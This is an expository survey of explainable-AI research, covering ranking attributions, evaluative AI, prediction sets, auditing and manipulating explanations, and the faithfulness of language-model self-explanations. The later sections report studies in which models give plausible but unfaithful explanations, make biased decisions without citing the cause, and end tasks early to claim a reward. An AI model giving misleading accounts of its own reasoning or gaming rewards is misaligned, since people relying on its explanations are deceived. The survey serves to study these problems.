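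A candidate's rank depends on their own score and on the other candidates' scores. Suppose an employer's software scores job applicants and shortlists the top three. Dana comes fourth, one point behind Omar.

| | Skills match | Test result | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 per % | 0.3 per % | 2 per year | – |
| Average applicant | 60% | 60% | 4 years | 56 |
| Omar (third) | 90% | 60% | 6 years | 75 |
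| Dana (fourth) | 90% | 70% | 4 years | 74 |
| Dana's contributions, compared with the average | +15 | +3 | 0 | +18 |
| Dana's contributions, compared with Omar | 0 | +3 | −4 | −1 |

The usual feature attribution, which compares Dana with the average applicant, contains no negative numbers and gives experience a contribution of zero, even though experience is the only input on which Omar beats her. Her skills match contributed most to her score, but it didn't affect which of them ranked higher because Omar's is the same. If either of the top two applicants withdrew, Dana would be on the shortlist with the same score and attribution.

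Using Omar as the reference point solves the problem for this pair. For a rule like this one, it gives the same result as subtracting Omar's attribution from Dana's. But some systems don't give each candidate a separate score. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) describes rankers that take two candidates for a job and predict which should come first. Such a system could put A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of individual scores can reproduce. According to *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), subtracting attributions is correct only when the data can be ranked consistently, which is rare in practice. The paper's method instead attributes the preference between the two items directly.

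Other methods explain the whole ranking. *RankSHAP* (2024) divides a ranking's quality among the inputs, so its numbers add up to the difference between the quality with all the inputs and the quality when average values replace them. The employer could learn from this that the test improves its shortlists in general, but Dana still wouldn't know why she came fourth.

*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) examines the ranking function's settings, such as its weights, instead of the candidates' data. Dana would have ranked above Omar if the weight on experience had been less than 1.5 points per year. She could dispute that weight, for instance if the job advertisement had said that experience was unimportant.

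Advice based on a rank is also less dependable than advice based on a fixed threshold. One more year of experience would have put Dana ahead of Omar, but next time a stronger group might apply.

### Explaining why one item ranks above another

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, usually explain one item at a time. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) instead explains why item T ranks above item C. Each explanation is a small set of items from the user's history. If the user had not watched or bought them, C would have ranked above T.

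Trying every possible set of items would take too long, so Varasteh and colleagues adapt a program that has learned to estimate how much each past item supports a recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the program does this for T and C separately and combines the results:

importance for the comparison = support for T × (1 − support for C)

For example, a film with a support of 0.9 for T and 0.8 for C gets 0.18, while one with 0.6 for T and 0.1 for C gets 0.54. The second film scores higher because it does more to put T above C, even though the first does more to put T on the list. In two other versions, the program learns directly from comparisons, using each user's top recommendation as T and a random item from ranks 2 to 10 as C.

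Varasteh and colleagues want such explanations to be true and short. Anyone with access to the recommender can check whether an explanation is true by deleting the items and producing the list again. Tests on several datasets showed that the method can find suitable items.

Earlier work, by contrast, compares the attributes of job candidates. In one example, one candidate has better results in two school exams, while the other has a better degree result and work experience. This comparison lists pros and cons but leaves out which candidate should come first and why.

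### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a system supporting an important decision often shouldn't recommend an option. People who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it or ignore it, and explanations help less than expected because many people hardly read them. Even an explanation of why A is better than B only supports the system's choice, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know the reasons for choosing B or how B compares with C.

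Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". The system may remove unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others to examine. The system then gives evidence for and against each option the person chooses. In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the system narrows seven diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding count in favour, and its asymmetrical shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against.

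Miller supports this with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He acknowledges that it will probably take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and that people may ignore the evidence too.

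One way to calculate such evidence is the "weight of evidence":

weight = log [ P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false) ]

If 40% of low-priced houses have no air conditioning and only 10% of other houses have none, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is positive, so a lack of air conditioning is evidence for a low price. A negative logarithm would be evidence against a low price. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses this measure in a tool that shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses in an image. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on formal models of argument, partly so that several systems with different sources could debate the same hypotheses.

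### Tests of Miller's proposal

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and to state how likely each answer was. The Brier score measures the error in these estimates, so lower is better.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Total time |
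|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence about it | 0.29 | 74% | 18% | 17.9 min |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% | 18.6 min |
| The evidence about all three prices, without a prediction | 0.27 | 53% | 24% | 18.1 min |

The group that saw evidence about all three options made significantly better estimates than the other two groups and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which lowers the scores of people who trust it. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, the group with recommendations would have chosen the right price in at least 74% of cases, and the group with evidence about all three options in at most 73%.

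Evidence can also mislead people even when it comes without a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up with 95 people, all the evidence about one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three options chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. Using 20 facts about each of four individuals, 375 people estimated how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. The pros and cons came from SHAP values and were shown as charts and text, which the "evaluative" group had to click to see.

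| Help given | Brier score | Time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 s |
| Pros and cons | 0.185 | 56.4 s |
| Recommendation, pros and cons | 0.201 | 57.2 s |
| Pros and cons on request ("evaluative") | 0.230 | 51.7 s |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, but all three groups with pros and cons were significantly slower than the other two. Those three groups didn't report significantly more mental effort. About 63% of the evaluative group opened both the pros and the cons every time, so the rest missed some of the evidence. Le and colleagues used a different design, in which participants saw evidence by default and had only six facts to consider.

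In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes people make. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

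The recommendations did change how much evidence people required before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as:

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people said yes when the theme was present, the false alarm rate is how often they said yes when it wasn't, and Z converts each rate to a standard scale. A threshold of 0 is neutral, and higher values mean a stronger tendency to say no. The threshold was 0.19 lower with only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, than with no help. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

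Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on whether a false alarm is worse than a miss. It would be worrying if the task were identifying criminal suspects. However, the baseline threshold in their analysis was 1.16, so people were already strongly inclined to say no, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral.

Miller co-wrote both studies that favour his proposal. None of the three studies tested experts making decisions in their own field, which is the use he intended.

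### Ranked diagnoses and prediction sets

A list of diagnoses ranked by probability gives a doctor alternatives, but the order ignores how serious each disease is. Suppose a system gives a skin lesion a 50% chance of being basal cell carcinoma, 30% actinic keratosis and 15% melanoma. A doctor may want to rule out melanoma first because it is the most dangerous of the three, yet it is listed third. Miller also warns that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the top diagnosis, just as a recommendation does. He suggests highlighting every diagnosis whose probability is close enough to the highest, perhaps without showing the numbers.

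Specialists seem to like seeing alternatives. In *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026), experts in gynaecological cancer reviewed reports written by an AI system and thought the alternative treatments and their comparative scores were particularly valuable for making decisions together with patients. This was their opinion of the reports, not a test of whether the scores improved decisions.

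Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long such a list should be. It produces a prediction set, which contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

1. Take past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model, for example 99 skin lesions.
2. For each one, note the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Find the cut-off that 90 of the 99 probabilities reach. Suppose it is 20%.
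4. For a new lesion, list every diagnosis with a probability above the cut-off.

The list is longer when the case is less certain. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones, and only on average, not for each patient or disease. The lists could therefore meet their 90% guarantee and still regularly leave out the disease that matters most. In the example above, the list would contain basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis but not melanoma.

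*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that the best way for people to use a prediction set is not fully defined. If the set for Alex contains both "repays" and "defaults", a loan officer can't calculate an expected profit from it, because that requires the 15%.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photos, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers, and one saw a prediction set about as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. People with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with the top three. They were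 clearly faster on only one task. On two of the three tasks, including emotions, the model's first answer was more accurate than people using the sets.

Long prediction sets can cancel out the benefit. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 599 people labelled images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. For difficult images of the kind the model knew, people were right about 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels, but only 53% when they averaged about 51. The images also differed, so set size may not explain the whole gap. For easy images that the researchers had distorted, people did better with only the model's top answer (90%) than with a prediction set (80%). The sets were most useful for difficult distorted images, where the model's top answer was usually wrong. People who used the sets took slightly longer than those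 with no help or a single answer.

Some systems prevent people from choosing anything outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports that people did better under this restriction than when they could also choose "other". Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the idea to a game about containing a wildfire, played by 1,600 people. The software rescaled the AI's score for each action to between 0 and 1 and, with a little randomness, allowed only actions that scored within a certain margin of the best one. With a well-chosen margin, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI.

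On the same scale, Alex's options would score 1 for no change, 0.97 for €500 and 0 for €2,000. With a margin of 0.05 and no randomness, a loan officer could choose between the first two, and might approve the €500 increase after learning something not included in the forecast. The officer still couldn't offer €300, because the software can only narrow the options on its list.

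## How much does an explanation reveal about the system that decided?

A bank can give Alex a true explanation that reveals almost nothing about its system. An explanation should be faithful, meaning true to how the system reached its decision. It should also be informative, meaning that it narrows down what the decision function could be more than the decision alone does. In Besold and Uckelman's loan example, the answer "the algorithm's output was no" is faithful but uninformative. Günther and colleagues point out that such an answer would still meet many of the criteria that researchers have proposed for good explanations.

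An explanation can also be informative without being faithful. The bank's system would refuse every applicant who meets both conditions in Alex's anchor, "utilisation at least 60% and at least 3 open loans, so refuse", even though the system contains no such rule.

### Functions that fit the explanation

Günther and colleagues start with F, the set of functions that the bank could plausibly be using, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. They then define two smaller sets:

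- F_predict contains the functions in F that give Alex the same score as the bank's real function.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

If the two sets are identical, the explanation is trivial. This happens, for example, when an employee makes up a plausible explanation without looking at the system.

An explanation that rules out a few functions can still be nearly worthless. A decision tree gives the same output to everyone in a given group, so its slope is zero except at the boundaries between groups. Telling Alex that the slope is zero rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at Alex's figures. The framework therefore requires F_explain to be less complex than F_predict. It measures this with Rademacher complexity, a standard tool from learning theory that shows how well a set of functions can match random labels:

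1. Pick n applicants at random.
2. Toss a coin for each one, and label them +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse).
3. Find the function in the set whose scores match these labels best.
4. Repeat many times and average the quality of the match.

As a formula, this is:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of applicant i, and g(xᵢ) is the applicant's score, on a scale from −1 to 1. A single function has a complexity of 0, because it agrees with random labels only by chance. A set of functions that can match any pattern of labels has a complexity of 1. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) is smaller than Rₙ(F_predict).

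### Three rules with the same counterfactual

Suppose the bank tells Alex that a utilisation of 40% would have led to approval. This is true of the bank's rule, but also of two others. Rule B is 60 − 0.5 × utilisation, which leaves out payments and loans. Rule C is the bank's rule with an extra 20 points deducted from anyone who uses less than 40% of their limit, perhaps because the bank earns little from such customers.

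| Applicant | Bank's rule | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 30, refused | 30, refused | 30, refused |
| Alex with a utilisation of 40% | 40, approved | 40, approved | 40, approved |
| Alex with a utilisation of 35% | 42.5, approved | 42.5, approved | 22.5, refused |
| Ben (like Alex, but no open loans) | 42, approved | 30, refused | 42, approved |

Alex would get the same letter under all three rules, so it doesn't show whether the loans mattered or whether it is safe to pay the card down to 35%.

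### Results for each kind of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove that several common explanations are uninformative if the set of possible functions is flexible enough. The gradient in the first row of the table gives how steeply the score changes with each input at the applicant's own figures.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable (smooth) functions; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
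| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the closest | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions of limited slope, if the explanation includes the new score |
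| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the closest | – | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions |

The proof for ordinary counterfactuals starts with any number of random applicants, labeled by coin toss. A very flexible set of functions contains one that gives Alex the right score and matches all the tosses. The counterfactual adds one more point, and the set also contains a function that matches this point along with the others. F_explain therefore matches random labels as well as F_predict does, so the explanation is uninformative.

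The argument fails for trees of limited depth. A tree with two levels of questions can sort applicants into at most four groups. Alex takes up one and the counterfactual another, which leaves two for the random applicants. Without the counterfactual, there would be three. The tree can therefore match fewer patterns of coin tosses, so the counterfactual is informative.

For gradients, besides a limit on the slope, either the slope has to change slowly or the explanation has to come with a guarantee that it stays nearly the same for applicants close to Alex. Otherwise, the gradient at Alex's figures may describe only a tiny ripple in a function that is almost linear overall.

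The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP uses the function's output for many people. But Alex's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on cases that share at least one input value with Alex. A deep enough tree can produce the required outputs for those cases and still match any labels for all other cases.

The two explanations that are informative even over very flexible sets both guarantee something about a whole region. Under the distance measure used earlier, lowering Alex's utilisation to 40% is a change of about 1.3, and closing one loan is a change of 1. If the bank guarantees that 40% is the closest counterfactual, Alex can conclude that closing one loan would not have been enough. Counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

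### What an applicant needs to know

One objection is that Alex wants to understand a single refusal, not reconstruct the bank's function. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods themselves examine how the function behaves for other inputs, so it is hard to judge a method from one explanation. This reasonably defends the framework as a test of methods, but it doesn't show that an "uninformative" explanation is useless to the person who receives it, since Alex still learns that one particular set of figures would have led to approval.

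However, Alex is unlikely to reapply with exactly those figures. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account who learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her application and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions can be false even when the counterfactual is correct.

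They propose adding an "explanation card" that shows how far the advice extends. Their sample card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might.

Alex's card could read, "Any utilisation of 40% or less is enough, provided your payment rate is at least 90% and you have no more than three open loans." This is true of the bank's rule, but a bank that used Rule C could not honestly write it.

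One objection is that no bank would use a rule as odd as Rule C. Günther and colleagues accept that such a rule may be unlikely but answer that applicants can't assume no bank would use one. The objection has some force because prior knowledge matters in their framework. If Alex knew that lower utilisation never counts against an applicant, which the bank could say in one sentence, the counterfactual would show that 35% is also safe.

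The 2025 framework also tests only whether an explanation is informative, not how much it reveals, so an explanation could pass and still be of little practical use.

### What many explanations reveal together

Günther and colleagues argue that if every explanation in a collection is uninformative, the whole collection is too, however large. With simpler functions, each additional explanation can help.

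*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many questions an auditor must ask to find out whether a model uses a certain input. It assumes that the auditor knows the type of model and that the company answers truthfully. For a linear model, a single counterfactual is enough if it is the closest one by straight-line distance, because its changes to the inputs are proportional to the model's weights.

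For Alex, that counterfactual is a payment rate of 90.5%, a utilisation of 59.7% and 0.6 open loans. Alex can't act on it because nobody can have 0.6 of a loan, but it shows that all three inputs affect the decision and how their weights compare. The more practical advice to lower utilisation to 40% doesn't show whether the other two inputs matter. A counterfactual that is good advice may therefore reveal less about the model.

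Other explanations helped the auditor less. In the worst case, anchors added nothing to what the decisions already showed, although typical anchors reduced the number of questions in tests on standard datasets. For decision trees, the auditor saw the path that led to each decision. The number of questions grew in proportion to the size of the tree in the worst case, but was considerably lower on average.

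Customers who don't trust a company could instead pool their letters and check them against one another. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses this approach for explanations that, like anchors and LIME, describe the system's behaviour in a region around each person. To check one explanation, the group needs the decisions made about several other people in the same region. If the regions are small, the group can need an enormous number of people.

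If a region includes half of all customers on each input, and the inputs are unrelated, a region defined by three inputs contains one customer in eight. With 20 inputs, it contains about one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations of complex systems this way, even if a charity coordinates them, and that an auditor would need more access to the model. Explanations that cover large regions are easier to check, and a moderately large group could check many of the loan anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. The analysis doesn't cover SHAP because it isn't clear what region a SHAP explanation describes.

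### Explainers with opposed interests

Developers looking for a fault in their own model have good reason to choose the most revealing explanation, but a bank that expects a complaint does not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests, because the explainer can choose among many defensible explanations. An examiner can't prove the chosen explanation wrong by comparing it with the true reason for the decision, because a complex model has no single true reason.

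The explainer can influence the result in several ways:

- It can choose the explanation. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- It can choose the model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model of the German data also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different SHAP values for the same patient.
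- It can choose the reference data. In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost the whole attribution from one input to another.

A company can also deliberately manipulate explanations by changing how its model treats the unrealistic altered cases that LIME and SHAP rely on. The explanations then look harmless, while the model's decisions about real people stay the same. A code review could in principle reveal this, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object to a company choosing one accurate model over another.

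They also argue that an examiner who can run the system doesn't need the company's explanations and should test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the system treats different groups. This is good advice for a regulator, although Yadav and colleagues show that a truthful explanation can save an examiner a lot of work. Alex has only the letter and can't run such tests. Simple models with readable rules leave less room for manipulation, and Bordt and colleagues expect them to be more robust, but knew of no research on how they perform when the two sides have opposed interests.

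### Showing that a decision was wrong

Even an honest explanation may not give someone grounds to have a decision reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that when a counterfactual, LIME or anchor explanation conflicts with a person's common-sense assumption, it can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near that person's case, even if the assumption is correct.

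For example, the bank would refuse Alex at a utilisation of 41% and approve at 40%. If two such similar applicants deserve the same decision, the bank is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. LIME gives even weaker evidence. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some similar applicants, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision.

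Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the bank's own standards:

- Equally good models disagree. If a bank could have trained 100 such models and 30 of them would approve Alex, at least 30 must be wrong, whatever the correct decision is. A model picked from them at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Alex.
- The bank used incorrect data, and the correct data would change the decision.
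- Facts that the model doesn't consider would change the decision. A student accused of cheating, for instance, could produce earlier drafts of an essay.

To find such evidence, people would need to see the data held about them, test a limited number of alternative inputs and submit further facts. They would also need to know how often equally good models produce different results for them.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are slightly more optimistic about counterfactuals. They ask only whether an explanation can justify a review, and they include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. "You would have got an interview if you were white" is a good reason to demand a review. But the employer could instead tell the applicant, perhaps just as truthfully, that one more year of experience would have been enough. Checking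 for discrimination may also take several counterfactuals, because a model could reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, but not if only their race or only their sex had been different.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If the bank has recorded Alex's utilisation wrongly, a counterfactual about utilisation may reveal the mistake, but one about open loans won't. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their data instead.

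They also suggest letting people test several counterfactuals of their own choice, with help from a case worker. The number of tests has to be limited because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model. If the bank revealed the score each time and Alex knew that the rule was linear, Alex could work out the whole rule from three well-chosen tests.

### What an outsider can check

The table applies these findings to the seven kinds of content. It assumes that Alex has only the letter, while an examiner can also run the bank's system on any inputs. The last column lists what neither can establish without the bank's records.

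| Content | What Alex can check | What an examiner can check by running the system | What requires records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied rules | Whether the rule, if complete, gives the stated decision | Whether the rule predicts other decisions | Whether it was the rule in force at the time |
| Inputs | Whether the listed values are correct | Whether changing an input changes the score | Which values and reference data the bank used |
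| Context | Whether a public fact, such as a published policy, is true | Only circumstances that the system takes as inputs or settings | What the circumstances were at the time |
| Causal factors | Very little without applying again | Whether the stated change reverses the decision | Whether the function has changed since; claims about the world also need outside data |
| Predicted future states | Almost nothing, since one outcome can't test a probability | Whether the system gives the same forecast again | What it forecast at the time, and how similar forecasts turned out |
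| Similar past cases | Whether the comparison holds for the figures given | How the system would treat the past case now | Whether the case exists and what the bank decided |
| Ranked options | Whether the order follows from the scores shown | Whether the system gives the options the same scores | Which options it considered at the time |

Running the system is most useful for checking a counterfactual, because a single test can show whether it is true. Showing that no smaller change would have worked takes many more tests. These tests show how the current system behaves, so if the bank has changed its rule since refusing Alex, an examiner needs to test the old version.

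## What do language models say when they explain their own decisions?

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. SHAP and LIME run experiments on a decision from outside the model, but the model writes a self-explanation itself, word by word, as it writes any other text. Because a self-explanation is free text, one paragraph can contain a rule, an input, a forecast and a past case.

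Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers self-explanations unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and warns that a tendency to please users can make them coherent but misleading. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them with a task). Plausibility is the easiest of the three to achieve because language models write fluently.

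### A loan refusal, sentence by sentence

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring rule with a language model. The model reads Alex's application, the bank's lending policy and some past decisions, and refuses a €2,000 increase. When a clerk asks why, it produces seven sentences:

| Sentence | Content | What would make it true of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Our policy rules out increases for customers who use over half their limit." | Applied rule | The policy contains this rule, and the model refuses less often without it |
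| "Your card utilisation of 60% counted most." | Input | The figure is correct, and changing it affects the answer more than comparable changes to other inputs |
| "Lending conditions are tighter this year." | Context | They are tighter, and the model refuses less often if its instructions describe them as normal |
| "With a utilisation of 40%, you would have qualified." | Causal factor | The model approves the same application with 40% |
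| "A higher limit would probably lead to missed payments." | Predicted future state | The model made or received this forecast before deciding |
| "We refused Cara, whose finances were similar." | Similar past case | The bank did refuse Cara, and the model refuses Alex less often without her case |
| "A €500 increase was also too risky." | Ranked option | The model compared this option before deciding |

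Most of these sentences can be false in two ways. The model may have invented the policy rule, or the rule may exist but not have affected the refusal. A clerk with the file can catch an invented rule, but checking whether a real rule affected the refusal requires running the model again on changed input.

One run isn't enough, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the model refuses Alex's real application in 27 of 30 runs, but refuses the version with 40% utilisation in only 6. The fourth sentence is then roughly right, although "would probably have qualified" would be more accurate. If the model instead refused the 40% version in 26 of 30 runs, Alex could pay down the card and still be refused.

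### Reasoning, rationales and logs

A model can write its explanation before or after its answer. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer is called chain-of-thought, and it can influence the answer because the model continues from its own text. A rationale requested after the answer can't influence it. Such a rationale can still describe the decision correctly, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. Chain-of-thought isn't a complete record of how the model decided, since the model can use a detail from its input without writing it down.

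Asking a language model for an explanation can change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked language models to make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a mathematical explanation. Three of the seven reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their choices in at least one condition, while the other four stayed stable. If a bank turned on explanations only for customers who complained, the model giving the explanations might therefore decide slightly differently from the one that made the original decisions.

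An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases. The software running the model can record every tool call and its result in a log called a trace. In Alex's case, the trace might show that the agent fetched the credit record, requested a forecast of the risk of default on €2,000 and issued the refusal. If the trace contains no forecast for €500, the last sentence of the letter looks doubtful.

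A log shows what the agent did but not why. The reasons that the model writes between steps are still self-explanations, and *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each stated intention against the action that followed. In the same study, GPT-5 read the logs of an airline customer service agent and marked which of six requirements each run violated, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The agent had lost track of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45% against 32%), so an error in the log of a failed run may not have caused the failure. These percentages are rough because the study used only 50 tasks.

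Few studies classify the reasons that agents give. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies the reasons given by agents that ended an experimental task early to claim a reward. The researchers developed seven categories from 100 passages written just before the agents stopped. The categories include weighing costs and benefits, misunderstanding the rules, craving and fatigue. A cost-benefit passage contains forecasts or ranked options, but fatigue fits none of the seven kinds of content in the loan letter. The paper treats the passages as behaviour to analyse, without assuming that they reveal causes. The task was artificial, so the categories may not suit decisions about loans or jobs.

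### Does the explanation mention what mattered?

Researchers can test a self-explanation by changing the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. An early version of this test, from 2023, inserted a single word into the input. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used related tests, found that the results depended heavily on the model and dataset, and therefore concluded that such explanations could not generally be trusted.

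Siegel and colleagues extended the word test to 75 models. One task describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must determine whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5 72B gave a probability of 99.8% to "can't tell". When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave 94% to "yes". Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish", the word that had changed the answer.

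The 2023 version had a loophole, because an explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every important word and gets a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues instead calculate:

score = correlation between "the word changed the answer" and "the explanation mentions the word"

The measure compares whether a word changed the model's decision with whether the model's explanation mentions that word, each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model scores zero if it mentions words that didn't change its decision as often as words that did. Larger models were consistently more faithful on this and the paper's other measures.

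Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the same idea to loans, hiring and university admissions:

1. A language model reads some applications and proposes characteristics that might matter, such as religion.
2. It writes two versions of each application that differ in one characteristic.
3. The model under test reasons about each version and decides.
4. The researchers test whether the decision changes significantly more often in one direction than in the other.
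5. If so, they check whether the reasoning cites the characteristic in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one study, seven models assessed 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five of the models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

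The single pair is weak evidence, because the model answered each version only once and its answer might have varied between runs of the same version. The pattern across 2,500 applications is much stronger evidence. The test is also lenient, because it counts a characteristic as cited even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details, sometimes calling them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could dismiss them this way every time, still favour one group, and pass the test.

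Researchers can also ask the model for a counterfactual and test it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models rewrite an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. But a successful rewrite may change more than it needs to. A model that lowered Alex's utilisation, closed all three loans and perfected the payment record would probably pass, but Alex wouldn't learn which change was needed. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often changed too much or too little.

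### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The main test of self-explanations today is counterfactual simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. "Counterfactual" here covers any changed input, whether or not the answer changes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model whose explanation is that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor safety rule, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone can use it to predict what the model will refuse.

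The test is close to asking whether an explanation is informative and, like Alex's anchor, an explanation can pass it without being faithful.

Hong and Roth (June 2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the test to compare self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Their protocol has two phases:

1. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second question, and predicts the model's answer to the second question.
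2. The predictor gets the same information plus an explanation of the first answer, and predicts again.

gain = accuracy in phase 2 − accuracy in phase 1

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, made the predictions. The 1,204 pairs of questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. For the attributions, a program altered parts of the passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, then put it into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, for three small models.

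| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
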